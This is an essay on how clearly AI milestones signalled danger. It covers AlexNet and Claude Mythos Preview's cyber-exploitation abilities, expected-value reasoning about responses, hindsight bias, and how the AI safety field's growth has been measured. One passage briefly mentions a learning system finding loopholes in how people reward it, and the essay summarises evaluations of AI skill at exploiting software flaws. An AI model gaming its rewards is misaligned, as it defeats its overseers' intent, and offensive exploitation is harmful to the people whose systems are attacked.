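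Experts disagreed sharply about Mythos. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* urged policymakers to treat the model, and the trend behind it, as a national security risk requiring urgent action. CEPA's *The Myths of Mythos* attributed some of the concern to a public relations campaign, and argued that the model only made it cheaper to do what the major signals intelligence agencies could probably do already. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quoted someone who said that the model could find more flaws with simpler instructions, which lowers the skill an attacker needs. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin told critics who thought his podcast's coverage was too alarmist that he was "50/50".

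Tests soon narrowed the disagreement. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model was a step up in a field already improving rapidly, with its clearest gains in simulated attacks that took many steps. But the journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute couldn't tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

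In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* reviewed the public evidence and separated two skills that many people had treated as one. An attacker has to find a weakness in a program and also work out how to exploit it, for example to run their own code on someone else's machine.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index of the ability to exploit flaws, and found Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a wide 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had seen no difference between the two models, partly because they had results for an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and partly because both models scored near the maximum on the older tests. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) had reported in May that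 GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised version of GPT-5.5, was level with Mythos in outside tests.

The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it, or about 3.6 times as high, in May. The rise could reflect greater spending rather than a leap in ability, because Project Glasswing also included up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview. If the count rises in step with spending, an older model with 3.6 times the budget would have produced the same result. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, but Mozilla rated the model as highly as elite human researchers.

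Epoch AI concluded that the jump in exploiting software flaws was real but that the practical gain in finding them was uncertain. For anyone deciding what to do that June, this evidence was enough to justify fixing software faster, since that would help even if the model was only a modest advance, but too weak to predict how many attacks would follow.

If criminals use similar models in a wave of attacks in 2028, historians will quote IAPS, and the April announcement will look like a warning that nobody could have missed. If no wave comes, they will probably quote CEPA and write about hype. They could easily be wrong, because companies might have prevented the attacks by fixing the flaws in time. To tell whether that happened or the danger was small, historians would need to know which flaws the companies fixed and what attackers tried.

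Anyone with a view about Mythos can guard against hindsight bias by recording that view now as a prediction that events could contradict. Wiblin's "50/50" is more honest than most verdicts, but people could argue for years over whether the model's abilities were "overstated". A probability that AI-written exploits will shut down a national payment system by the end of 2028 would be much harder to reinterpret.

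### Which were clearer than AlexNet

It was obvious at once that AlexNet was better than its rivals at its task, and clear after about a year that it was important for the rest of computer vision. At the end of 2014, it was still unclear what AlexNet implied about dangerous AI. The other six results compare with it as follows.

| Result | What was clear within a year | What informed people disputed | Compared with AlexNet |
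|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | It had beaten the champion and could do nothing but play chess | Whether its search counted as intelligence | Clearer, as a narrow achievement |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | Computer Go had taken an exceptional leap, using neural networks | Whether the method would work outside games | Clearer |
| Transformer, 2017 | It translated better after less training | How much the design mattered elsewhere | Less clear |
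| GPT-2, 2019 | Predicting words was enough to produce fluent text | Whether larger models would learn to reason | Clearer about misuse, no clearer about the method's future |
| GPT-3, 2020 | A much larger model had gained new abilities, and the trend had held | How far the trend would go, and what it would bring | Clearer, but not from its benchmark scores |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | It was far better than earlier models at exploiting flaws | How much better it was at finding them, and how much harm would follow | Much clearer about the danger |

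As with AlexNet, people in nearly every case accepted the result and disputed how far the method would reach, and both enthusiasts and sceptics made serious mistakes. They had said little about danger in 2012, when AlexNet, a program for labelling photographs, gave them less direct reason to worry. By 2016 people were publicly debating whether AlphaGo brought general AI closer, and in 2019 OpenAI itself raised the risk that GPT-2 could be misused. In 2026 Marcus argued in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* that the question of whether the model was general AI was a red herring, since a system can do harm without being general AI.

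## Whether unclear significance excuses inaction

At the end of 2014, informed people still couldn't tell whether AlexNet had brought dangerous AI any closer. That uncertainty affects how much people should have done, but it may not excuse doing nothing, though a defender of the AI safety field might argue that nobody has to respond to an ambiguous result. People respond to ambiguous evidence all the time. For example, a driver who hears an odd noise from the brakes takes the car to a garage without waiting for proof that they are failing.

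### No fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the best-known essay on this problem, "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", in 2017. Artificial general intelligence means AI that can do roughly everything the human mind can. Two of the essay's arguments support different conclusions about AlexNet.

People living through events often don't know which signs matter or what they mean. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky argues that hindsight hides this confusion, because a later reader knows which facts to notice and what each meant.

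Both of his examples are inventions that worked, so he chose them by their outcome. But he also grants that people said "fifty years" when fifty years was about right. He argues that an invention feels equally far off to someone who can't see how to build it, whether it is close or decades away. Karpathy's gloomy October 2012 post is an example, because his difficulty in seeing how a computer could understand a joke was a poor guide to how long it would take.

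This argument weakens the verdict that people ignored AlexNet, because it gives a reason to doubt that they could have recognised its significance. In his second argument, Yudkowsky rejects the conclusion many people would draw from this, that it was sensible to wait for clearer evidence. He thinks no result short of general AI will convince everyone, since a sceptic can always reply that the latest task was easier than it looked. Anyone who waits for an undisputed sign will therefore act too late or never.

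Yudkowsky borrowed an analogy from the AI researcher Stuart Russell. If astronomers spotted an alien spaceship due to land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it at once. Yudkowsky argued that someone with a real reason to wait would have a timetable of what to do and when, and he saw no such timetables for AI. He had also learned from raising money for MIRI that people who planned to donate "next year" were often still planning to a year later.

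The second argument revives the charge of neglect by letting critics concede that AlexNet was an unclear sign and object that people had no plan for acting on such signs. This charge has little to do with AlexNet, because if nobody should wait for a sign, the work should have begun well before 2012. It also applies mainly to machine learning researchers, funders and governments, since MIRI was already at work. Critics can still complain that MIRI studied theory when it could also have studied neural networks, but an argument for starting early doesn't settle what to study.

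Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, agrees with about half of the essay but doubts that people need an alarm. She thinks concern about a risk usually grows gradually, as someone mentions it tentatively, others look into it and a few stake their reputations on it. Worry about the ozone layer seems to have spread this way. A few people investigated, the US National Academy of Sciences backed their hypothesis in 1976, and several countries then banned the chemicals responsible. Grace admits that this process may be too slow for AI, but she warns against rushing to act just because no alarm will come. She is right, because even if people shouldn't wait for an alarm, they still have to work out which responses have benefits that outweigh their drawbacks.

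### What a 5% chance justifies

Fermi's 90% confidence left a 10% chance of a chain reaction. The physicist Leo Szilard later recalled that Fermi called this a remote possibility, and that their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means we may die of it. Rabi was weighing the probability together with the stakes. The same idea gives a standard for judging responses to a milestone. A response is warranted when

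*p* × *B* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the milestone matters, *B* is the benefit of acting early if it does, and *C* is the cost, including the value of whatever people would have done instead. Put another way, *p* has to be greater than *C* ÷ *B*.

Suppose a safety researcher in late 2012 gives AlexNet a 5% chance of being a step towards dangerous AI. She measures effort and benefits in months of one researcher's work. The numbers are invented.

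| Response | Cost | Benefit if AlexNet matters | Expected benefit at 5% | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person reads the papers for a month | 1 | 40 | 2 | 2.5% |
| One researcher studies neural networks for two years | 24 | 600 | 30 | 4% |
| A field of 20 researchers changes direction for two years | 480 | 2,400 | 120 | 20% |

A 5% chance justifies the month of reading but is far too low to justify changing the whole field's direction. On these figures, a field that continued with its theory in 2013 was right to do so, but AlexNet's unclear significance does not excuse the field if nobody in it spent a month on the neural network papers.

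Assigning one researcher is a much closer call. If the benefit were 400 months instead of 600, the probability needed would be 6%, and 5% would no longer be enough. The charge that MIRI and its funders assigned nobody to neural network safety concerns this response, so people who agree about nearly everything else could still disagree about that charge.

Reading is worth more than the table shows, because a reader may change her mind. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the papers raise her estimate to 32% and a 90% chance that they lower it to 2%, which keeps the average at 5%. At 32%, changing the field's direction has an expected benefit of 768 months and takes 480, a net gain of 288. A 10% chance of that gain is worth about 29 months of work, and reading the papers takes her one month.

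Even if AI could kill everyone, it doesn't follow that any probability justifies any response, or that everybody is guilty of ignoring everything. The researchers who would change direction already hope that their theory will prevent the same catastrophe, so the huge stakes raise *C* as well as *B*. *B* also covers only the gain from acting early, so if the field could have caught up in 2015 with little loss, *B* was small, however bad the danger.

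AlexNet also competed for attention with other striking results. In the earlier example, 2 of 40 such results became turning points, so each had a 5 per cent chance. Studying each of the 40 for a month would occupy more than three people for a full year. That might still be worthwhile, but it is a lot for a field with a handful of organisations, which could reasonably have skimmed most of the results and studied a few.

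Some responses do harm besides taking up researchers' time. *The Lemoine Effect*, an essay on the website of a book that Yudkowsky co-wrote, argues that the most easily alarmed person raises every alarm about AI too early, others rightly dismiss it, and the issue is then hard to raise again even after the technology improves. The title refers to Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who said in 2022 that one of the company's language models was sentient. "Every alarm" is probably too strong, since early worry about the ozone layer didn't prevent action later. But a public warning about a program that labelled photographs might well have made AI safety somewhat less credible, while a month of private reading would not have.

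### Whether the doubt was partly social

The calculation treats the researcher's 5% as an honest reading of the evidence. Yudkowsky suspects that much of what people call uncertainty about AI is really a fear of looking foolish. His main evidence is an experiment in Latané and Darley's *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968).

Participants filled in a questionnaire while the psychologists piped smoke into the room through a vent. Among those who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. The psychologists also tested eight groups of three real participants, and someone reported the smoke in only three of the groups. If all three people had behaved as people did alone, at least one would have reported it in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Eight groups is a small sample, but chance is very unlikely to explain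 so large a gap.

The interviews afterwards matter most for a historian. Participants who hadn't reported the smoke said they had decided it wasn't a fire, not that they had been embarrassed. Many took it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Almost all said they had paid little attention to the other people in the room. If doubts about AlexNet arose in the same way, records from the time would contain sincere technical reasons, written by people who didn't know their colleagues' calm had affected them. Those records would be good evidence of what people believed but weaker evidence of why they believed it.

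Grace questions whether the groups were the ones making a mistake. The smoke was harmless, and people on their own may be too quick to worry. She also points to an earlier experiment by the same psychologists, in which people who heard someone having a seizure in another room were slower to help if they thought others had heard it too. The others couldn't see them, so a fear of looking scared doesn't easily explain the delay. Grace suspects that people in a group find it hard to do anything conspicuous, cautious or not. She doubts that an alarm would help much. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, which the researchers never wrote up, a smoke alarm rang and the participant sitting with actors still stayed put.

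The smoke experiment probably applies best to university researchers. A student who brought up human extinction at a laboratory meeting in 2013 risked looking odd in front of calm, more senior colleagues. The experiment applies poorly to MIRI, whose staff had accepted looking odd years earlier. Any social pressure on them would have come from one another, perhaps from a shared belief that neural networks were unpromising, and an experiment with strangers and smoke can't show how strong that pressure was. Unlike the experiment's subjects, people in AI also had years to think and could write to anyone in the world, but they had no agreed response, like leaving the room and telling someone in charge.

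Yudkowsky's test for this kind of doubt is whether you would act readily if everyone shared your probability and agreed on the right response. If you would, your hesitation isn't about the probability. A historian can't run this test on the people of 2012, but she can look for letters in which they sounded more worried than they did in print.

### When "nobody could have known" is false

Social pressure is one reason to be wary of excusing the field too easily. A simpler reason is that "nobody could have known" is no excuse if some people did know and gave reasons that others could have checked. In *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, Gwern names two people whose predictions closely matched what happened: Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose laboratory built the Swiss traffic-sign program, and Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec's forecasts are easier to assess because he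 published his arithmetic and later wrote a history of the dates he had predicted.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated the computing power needed to match the brain by starting with the retina, which detects edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 100 trillion. Moravec extrapolated the long fall in the price of computing and expected a machine that powerful to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s.

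Two of his other predictions fit AlexNet well. He predicted that AI researchers would have to wait for cheap machines, because the owners of supercomputers had more valuable uses for them. He also predicted that as computers grew faster, programs that learned from examples would increasingly replace hand-written ones. Fourteen years later, AlexNet learned from examples using two graphics chips.

Moravec also argued that AI researchers' decades of failed promises were little evidence of what faster machines could do, because for most of that time their computers had been stuck at about a million instructions per second. When faster machines reached robotics laboratories in the 1990s, robots began to drive long distances. A sceptic could have checked this well before 2012.

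The argument was also familiar inside AI safety. Bostrom (1998), one of the field's founders, made a case for taking fast progress seriously 14 years before AlexNet. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* used estimates of the brain's processing power to argue that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the 21st century.

But a reader in 2012 also had good reasons to discount these forecasts. As Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recounts, his dates had moved a long way:

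| When he made the forecast | Computing power needed (operations per second) | When it could arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | In about ten years, with an effort like the Apollo programme |
| Late 1970s | Not restated | In about 20 years, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | 2020 or 2030, for $10,000 |
| 1990s | 100 trillion | About 2030, for $1,000 |

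Moravec's first two forecasts depended on spending that never came, so strictly speaking they didn't fail. Still, his estimate of the computing power needed had grown a hundredfold, and anyone who had followed him since 1974 could reasonably have expected another revision. Other experts had done worse, including those who kept promising a champion chess program within ten years. In the 1970s, Moravec's colleagues thought his estimate was far too pessimistic. His own adviser, John McCarthy, thought that existing computers were fast enough and that progress in AI depended on theoretical breakthroughs.

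His forecast was also about hardware. A reader who accepted every step could expect cheap, powerful computers in the 2020s, but couldn't deduce that a neural network would win an image contest in 2012 or that such networks would become the dominant method in machine learning.

These forecasts show that it was reasonable to give neural networks a small but real chance, though they don't show that people should have been confident. If one in ten forecasts as carefully argued as Moravec's comes true, then a reader had grounds for about 10%, which in the earlier example is enough to justify the month of reading and the single researcher. "Nobody could have known" may be correct about the rise of neural networks, but people could have known there was a one-in-ten chance of it.

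### Wrong or unlucky

Gwern had also dismissed neural networks, and asks about everyone who did, "Were we wrong, or just unlucky?" They were wrong if the evidence supported a higher probability than they gave, and unlucky if a low probability was correct but neural networks succeeded anyway. Most ancient Greek astronomers falsely concluded that the Earth does not go round the Sun, but one of their arguments was good. If the Earth did, the stars should have seemed to shift during the year, and no one could see them do so.

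A single outcome can't settle the question, because even a perfect forecaster who gives ten unrelated events a 10% chance each should expect one of them to happen. Gwern also asks which graph people should have believed, and can't remember one that showed neural networks' performance improving. Moravec's graph showed only the price of computing. Someone who gave neural networks a 10% chance in 2010 may therefore have been unlucky, but giving them almost no chance was probably wrong, because Moravec's argument deserved more credence than that.

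The success of deep learning is some evidence about how clear its significance was at the time. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* that after learning an outcome, it is often rational to think the earlier evidence supported it more strongly than you had thought. People at the time may have had evidence that has since disappeared, and evidence usually points towards the truth. Even someone who has all the evidence may be unsure what it supports. In one of Hedden's examples, you are analysing data on a chemical and a rare cancer but can't remember the right formula. One version gives an exposed person a 99.9% chance of cancer and the other gives 0.1%. If you then learn that an exposed person got the cancer, you should be almost certain that the first version was right.

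The same reasoning applies to AlexNet, with less extreme numbers. Suppose a historian can't decide whether the records of 2012 supported a 10% or a 40% chance that neural networks would take over machine learning. She gives the two figures equal weight, so her estimate is 25%. The takeover was four times as likely if 40% was right, so learning that it happened should raise her confidence in that figure from 50% to 80%, and her estimate to 34%. The outcome justifies that nine-point increase, but if she now puts the chance of the takeover at 80%, hindsight bias is a more likely explanation.

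If Hedden is right, the students in Fischhoff's experiments who credited others with too much foresight may also have reasoned sensibly from an outcome they believed had happened, even though this made their guesses less accurate. But Hedden accepts that people can shift their estimates too far, or for bad reasons such as protecting their self-esteem.

*Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias*, an essay on LessWrong, extends the point to people's own past opinions. It argues that someone who generally trusts her judgement, but isn't sure what she used to think, should take an event as a sign that she half expected it. A reader objected that a person's past probability is a fixed fact. That is true, but she may have to estimate it if she never wrote it down. If she did write it down, she has no excuse for misremembering it.

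The outcome is a good guide to what the earlier evidence favoured only if that evidence was more likely to point the right way than the wrong way, and for neural networks it may not have been. In Gwern's account, they performed worst compared with their rivals when computers were weak, so decades of results counted against a method that later won. If that is right, the success of deep learning is a poor reason to think that the evidence favoured it in 2005, and people who rejected neural networks then probably did so more because the evidence was misleading than because they judged it badly. That doesn't excuse anyone who still rejected neural networks at the end of 2014, after they had won three contests in a row.

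## Finding responses that the counts miss

Histories usually judge the field's response to AlexNet by counting safety organisations, staff, papers or money. A change that shows up in those counts is a measured response, while a real change in someone's beliefs, plans or work that they miss is an unmeasured response. For example, a safety researcher who spent a month of 2013 reading neural network papers would have done what a 5% chance of danger called for, but no statistic would show it. Before concluding that nobody responded, a historian has to know how big a response the counts could have missed.

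### Counting organisations and staff

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a LessWrong post, is one of the fullest recent counts. It lists the safety organisations known in 2025 and gives each one's starting date and estimated staff in full-time equivalents (two half-time people count as one). There are 70 entries for technical research and 45 for policy, governance and advocacy, with about 1,100 people in total, up from an estimated 400 in 2022. The technical side grew slowly from 2010 to 2020 and much faster afterwards.

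The author had only a current staff figure for each organisation and applied it to every year since the organisation began, so the flat early part of that curve is not proof that AlexNet changed nothing. The curve counts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in every year from 2010. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), written much closer to the time, estimated that DeepMind had three or four at the end of 2016, most of whom had just joined.

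The effect is clear when the technical entries for each year are added up and set beside AI Impacts' estimates of what the field spent:

| Year | Technical staff implied by the 2025 list | Estimated spending on AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 51 | No estimate |
| 2013 | 51 | No estimate |
| 2014 | 56 | $1.75 million |
| 2015 | 56 | $3.3 million |
| 2016 | 108 | $6.6 million |

The method makes the early field look too big and its growth too small. From 2012 to 2015 the implied staff count rises by five people, all at the company GoodAI. MIRI's entry would still be 10 if its staff had doubled or halved in those years. Spending nearly doubled between 2014 and 2015, while the implied staff count did not change.

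Commenters noticed the problem. One who had been around in 2015 would have guessed that at most 30 people were then working on extinction risk from AI. The author agreed that the post's figure of about 50 was too high, and suggested that a more realistic model would start each organisation with one person and add staff steadily, as a 2022 version of the analysis had done. Lowering the 2015 figure to 30 would raise the average growth in technical staff over the following ten years from about 28% a year to about 35%.

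Another commenter noted that the 2016 estimate had risen from under 50 in the earlier version to over 100 in the new one. The commenter suspected that each update adds people who had been working unnoticed for years, so the 2025 total could also be far too low. The author attributed the increase to a longer list of organisations and the switch to constant staff figures. The switch probably explains much of it, since DeepMind alone accounts for 30 of the 108 people in the new estimate.

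A list compiled in 2025 also over-represents organisations that lasted. Only three of the technical organisations it includes have closed, all in 2024, which is implausibly few for a field of small non-profits and research groups going back to 2000. It omits the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and the research group Ought, both of which appear in Timelines Wiki. AI Impacts counted more than 50 organisations with explicit safety programmes in 2016, but the two lists together contain only 16 that began by then. Many of the others were probably university projects funded by short grants.

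The author based the staff figures on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and described the final number for each organisation as an intuitive guess. When a commenter was surprised by the low figures for Anthropic and DeepMind, the author explained that the list covered teams working on safety full time and could leave out many people who sometimes work on safety.

The same rule leaves out most academics who work on safety without calling it that. This is a particular problem for AlexNet, because people who took up neural networks in response to it would have gone to machine learning laboratories, and few of those are on a list of safety organisations.

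### What the count could have detected

Even a perfect list would be a crude measure for these years, because so few organisations existed. The technical list has four that began between 2000 and 2011, or one every three years. At that rate, one new organisation should have appeared between 2013 and 2015, and one did, so AlexNet appears, from the count alone, to have made no difference.

Suppose that it had in fact doubled the rate, so that the expected number was two. If organisations start independently of one another, the number that appear follows a Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of each possible count when the average is known. With an average of two, the chance of seeing one or none is

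e⁻² × (1 + 2) ≈ 0.41

A doubling of the rate would therefore have gone unnoticed about 41% of the time. The rate would have to have risen almost fivefold for a count of one or none to have less than a 5% chance.

A count of exactly one has a 37% chance if nothing changed and a 27% chance if the rate doubled, so it is only weak evidence that nothing changed. Someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should now give "nothing changed" about a 58% chance.

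The result also depends on small choices about dates. The list gives 2016 as the year OpenAI began, but Timelines Wiki puts its founding in 2015, which would double the count for 2013 to 2015 from one to two. The list has five technical organisations for 2016 alone, a number that an unchanged rate would almost never produce. A historian who stops at the end of 2015 finds no growth, and one who stops a year later finds a great deal. (Two of the five are the research groups of individual academics, which rarely have a clear starting date.)

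Four non-technical organisations began between 2013 and 2015: the Center on Long-Term Risk, the Future of Life Institute, The Future Society and AI Impacts. Combining the two lists, and counting DeepMind once, gives four organisations in the twelve years to 2011 and five in the three years from 2013. If the rate had not changed, there would be only about a 0.4% chance of five or more in three years, so this growth is unlikely to be luck.

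But two of the first four date from 2010 and 2011. If the field had already reached one new organisation per year before AlexNet, there would be about an 18% chance of five or more appearing in three years. The growth may have started before anyone had heard of AlexNet, but the counts are too small to tell. A lack of visible growth is weak evidence that nobody responded, and visible growth would be equally weak evidence that people responded to AlexNet.

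### Counting papers and money

There are more papers than organisations, so chance affects a count of papers less, but someone has to decide which papers are about safety. ETO, a project that tracks trends in AI research, notes that safety research has no authoritative journal and no widely accepted standard for what belongs in it, so ETO had to write its own definition.

Whether researchers appear to have responded to a milestone can depend on which papers are counted. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched three databases for papers from 1985 to 2019 and found a marked rise from 2015. They adjusted their searches until about 90% of a sample of the results were relevant to a broad field that includes privacy, fairness and explaining a program's decisions. Decision trees and fuzzy systems, two older methods, were among the most common keywords. Most of the growth came from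 work on explaining decisions, much of which has little to do with catastrophe. Work on AI ethics had been growing since 2003 and began growing rapidly around 2010, before AlexNet.

Juric and colleagues also note that they didn't read all the papers, that the number of places to publish was growing anyway, and that a good deal of safety work appeared only in blog posts and comments. MIRI later decided to keep most of its research private. In 2013 a safety researcher would probably have posted their first thoughts on neural networks on a forum, so this count would miss the documents that matter most for AlexNet.

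Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and found increasing growth since 2016. They "assume" the spread of deep learning caused part of it, which is a reasonable guess. Their largest group of papers deals with noisy data and outliers, which engineers would have studied even if no one had feared superintelligence.

The number of safety papers may also rise just because more AI papers are published. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports both the number of safety papers and their share of the papers that conferences accepted. The number rose about 38-fold, from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, but the share rose only about 13-fold, from 0.5% to 6.4%, because the conferences were accepting about three times as many papers overall. A count for 2012 to 2016 would need the same correction, since machine learning was growing quickly then too.

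Spending on AI safety is easier to define. According to AI Impacts, almost all the work in 2014 took place at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, which together spent $1.75 million. The estimate for 2016 is nearly four times as high, partly because several researchers left non-profits for DeepMind and OpenAI, where the same person could cost about ten times as much. AI Impacts warned that spending had probably grown more than output. The figures cover only people who said they worked on AI safety or whom others in the field identified as doing so. They also start in 2014, so they can't show what changed just after AlexNet.

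### Plans, conversations and careers

To find the responses that the counts miss, a historian has to look at what particular people did. She also has to ask why each change happened, because some may have had causes other than AlexNet, such as the publication of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in mid-2014 or the arrival of new donors in 2015.

The years between AlexNet and the book are therefore the most informative, since nothing that happened then could be a response to the book. The best-documented change of plan from those years is MIRI's, and it shows little sign of being a reaction to AlexNet. According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI turned from writing and outreach to technical research in 2013, and the agenda it pursued was "highly theoretical". AI Impacts likewise says that MIRI's technical agenda in 2014 placed little emphasis on deep learning.

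MIRI did change course later. In *A new MIRI research program with a machine learning focus*, MIRI (2016) announced that three people, half its research team, would spend most of their time for at least a year on the safety of advanced machine learning systems. MIRI (2016) gave its reasons in slides from that August: future AI might be substantially similar to existing machine learning, and general AI might arrive within 20 years.

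Those reasons concern deep learning, not Bostrom's book, and people wrote them down at the time. They are good evidence of a response that the staff count misses, because MIRI's count is 10 in every year. But the announcement came in May 2016, three and a half years after AlexNet and two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and the reasons fit a response to either result or to the whole run of results between them.

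Private conversations started earlier. In October 2013, Holden Karnofsky, who helped found Open Philanthropy, invited MIRI's leaders to a discussion with two researchers, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt. Karnofsky begins the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, by admitting that the three of them often complained to each other that MIRI's strategy was bad, and adds that he doesn't really know what MIRI is doing or why.

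The conversation shows that informed people were questioning the field's direction a year after AlexNet, mostly in unrecorded discussions. It isn't evidence that AlexNet was the reason, because people can object to a strategy on many grounds. We know about this meeting only because a transcript exists, and there is no separate record of the complaints that led to it.

Careers are easier to trace than conversations, but a move into AI safety after 2012 was not necessarily a response to deep learning. Nate Soares was working at Google when he attended a MIRI workshop in December 2013, and MIRI offered him a job soon afterwards. When he introduced himself as MIRI's new head in a 2015 newsletter, he mentioned the workshop but no AI result. On this evidence, it would be wrong to count his move as a response to deep learning. The deep learning student who wrote about his motives in The Real AI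 is a much better example of such a response, but no list of safety staff would have included him in 2013.

### DeepMind and Google

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 and, according to press reports at the time, agreed to set up an ethics board as part of the deal. This is one of the few known cases from before Bostrom's book in which worry about advanced AI affected a large company's decisions. The agreement would not appear in a count of organisations, papers or safety researchers.

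The terms came little more than a year after AlexNet, but DeepMind's founders were already worried before it, so AlexNet may not have been the cause. In *General Purpose Learning Machines*, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015) say that for years they had been arguing that machine learning was progressing rapidly and defending safety and ethics as a serious topic. This account is their own and makes them look good, but they had founded the company in 2010, two years before AlexNet.

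The success of deep learning probably explains why Google wanted to buy DeepMind and why the founders could ask for conditions, but it explains much less about why the founders wanted these particular ones. AlexNet may have given people who were already concerned more power to act, without changing anybody's mind about the danger. An ethics board is also only a promise until it does something, so the conditions are better evidence of concern than of safety work.

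### The Puerto Rico conference

In January 2015 the new Future of Life Institute brought leading AI researchers from universities and companies to Puerto Rico to talk with experts in economics, law and ethics. Six months later MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) called this meeting the turning point for the field. MIRI made that judgement before OpenAI existed or AlphaGo had played in public, but it had taken part in the meeting itself.

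Most of what people said at the 2015 Puerto Rico conference is lost. Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) explains that the organisers invited no media and promised not to share anyone's statements without permission, so that people could speak freely. If a famous researcher told the room that the ImageNet results had changed his mind, those rules kept it out of the record. Historians have the open letter and the list of research priorities, which show what people were willing to sign.

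The charity evaluator GiveWell, where Open Philanthropy began, was looking into the risks of advanced AI when it learned that a conference on the subject was coming. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* says that it paused most of this work and then attended the conference. For some months, a future major funder of AI safety did very little about AI because it was waiting to hear from the right people. A historian who had only its list of grants would mistake this response to the conference for neglect.

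GiveWell also gives reasons, reporting that many machine learning researchers said the field had made substantial progress in recent years. But it also mentions Bostrom's book, one of the few things it kept reading during the pause. The news of progress and the book reached the same people within months of each other.

### OpenAI and "Concrete Problems"

OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015, while machine learning researchers were meeting at NeurIPS (then called NIPS). Krakovna (2015), in *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning*, describes "a visceral sense of how quickly the field of machine learning is progressing". Attendance had almost doubled in a year, to nearly 4,000.

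OpenAI's founding was certainly a response to deep learning, since Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's inventors, was a cofounder. But it was only a small safety response in its first year. OpenAI set out to build advanced AI as well as to make it safe, and AI Impacts guessed that it had between 0.5 and 1.5 researchers working on safety at the end of 2016, although the 2025 list shows 15 from the start.

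"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out in mid-2016. Amodei and Steinhardt, who had met with MIRI in October 2013, co-wrote it with others. It covers problems such as how to stop a learning system from finding a loophole in the way people reward it, and how to let it try new actions without doing damage. These problems concern the kind of system that machine learning researchers were building, whereas Bostrom had kept his argument independent of any method. Deep learning therefore probably shaped what the paper was about, even if Bostrom's book helped make the subject respectable.

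### Separating deep learning from Bostrom's book

People who described the change soon afterwards mostly credited *Superintelligence*. In *The AI Safety Landscape*, the blogger Peter (2016) recalled that two and a half years earlier Yudkowsky had complained, with some justification, that virtually nobody outside MIRI was working on existential risk from AI. By 2016 Peter could hardly tell a MIRI talk from one by someone in mainstream AI. He attributed most of the shift to the book and a smaller part to MIRI's move towards machine learning. AI Impacts also dates the field's rapid growth from the book.

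Peter thought the book had done little to change discussion among people who were already interested, but had greatly increased the number willing to express concern, because it looked academic enough to cite. If he is right, some people may have started worrying because of deep learning but said so publicly, where historians can find it, only once they had the book to cite. Peter was reporting his impressions, though, and nobody surveyed these people in 2013.

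Burden and colleagues, who credit both causes with the field's growth, add that deep learning encouraged experiments by giving researchers a better idea of what advanced AI might look like. This suggests that the content of a response can be much better evidence of its cause than its size is. The book alone could have led someone to start working on the theory of ideal agents in 2015, but someone who began experimenting on the safety of neural networks also needed networks that were advanced enough to be worth studying.

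In many cases, though, the question of which cause was responsible has no single answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 people would have entered the field with neither the book nor deep learning, 20 with either one alone, and 50 with both. Taking away either one loses 30 people, although the two together added only 40. A historian who credits one cause with 30 people and treats the remaining 10 as the whole effect of the other has made an arithmetic mistake.

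The historian needs to examine new funding in the same way. A grant can pay for work that a researcher had wanted to do since 2012. The grant then explains when the work was done, but the reason for it was the researcher's earlier change of mind. The historian would need an old proposal or a rejected application to distinguish that case from one in which a researcher became interested in safety when the funding appeared.

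### How long a response takes to appear

Delays make the causes even harder to separate. Soares went to his first workshop in December 2013, and the technical agenda he worked on was ready 13 months later, for Puerto Rico in January 2015. The Future of Life Institute awarded its first grants in 2015, but AI Impacts assumed that the universities spent none of the money that year, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest afterwards. "Concrete Problems" came out more than two and a half years after Amodei and Steinhardt met with MIRI, though nobody has shown that the meeting led to the paper.

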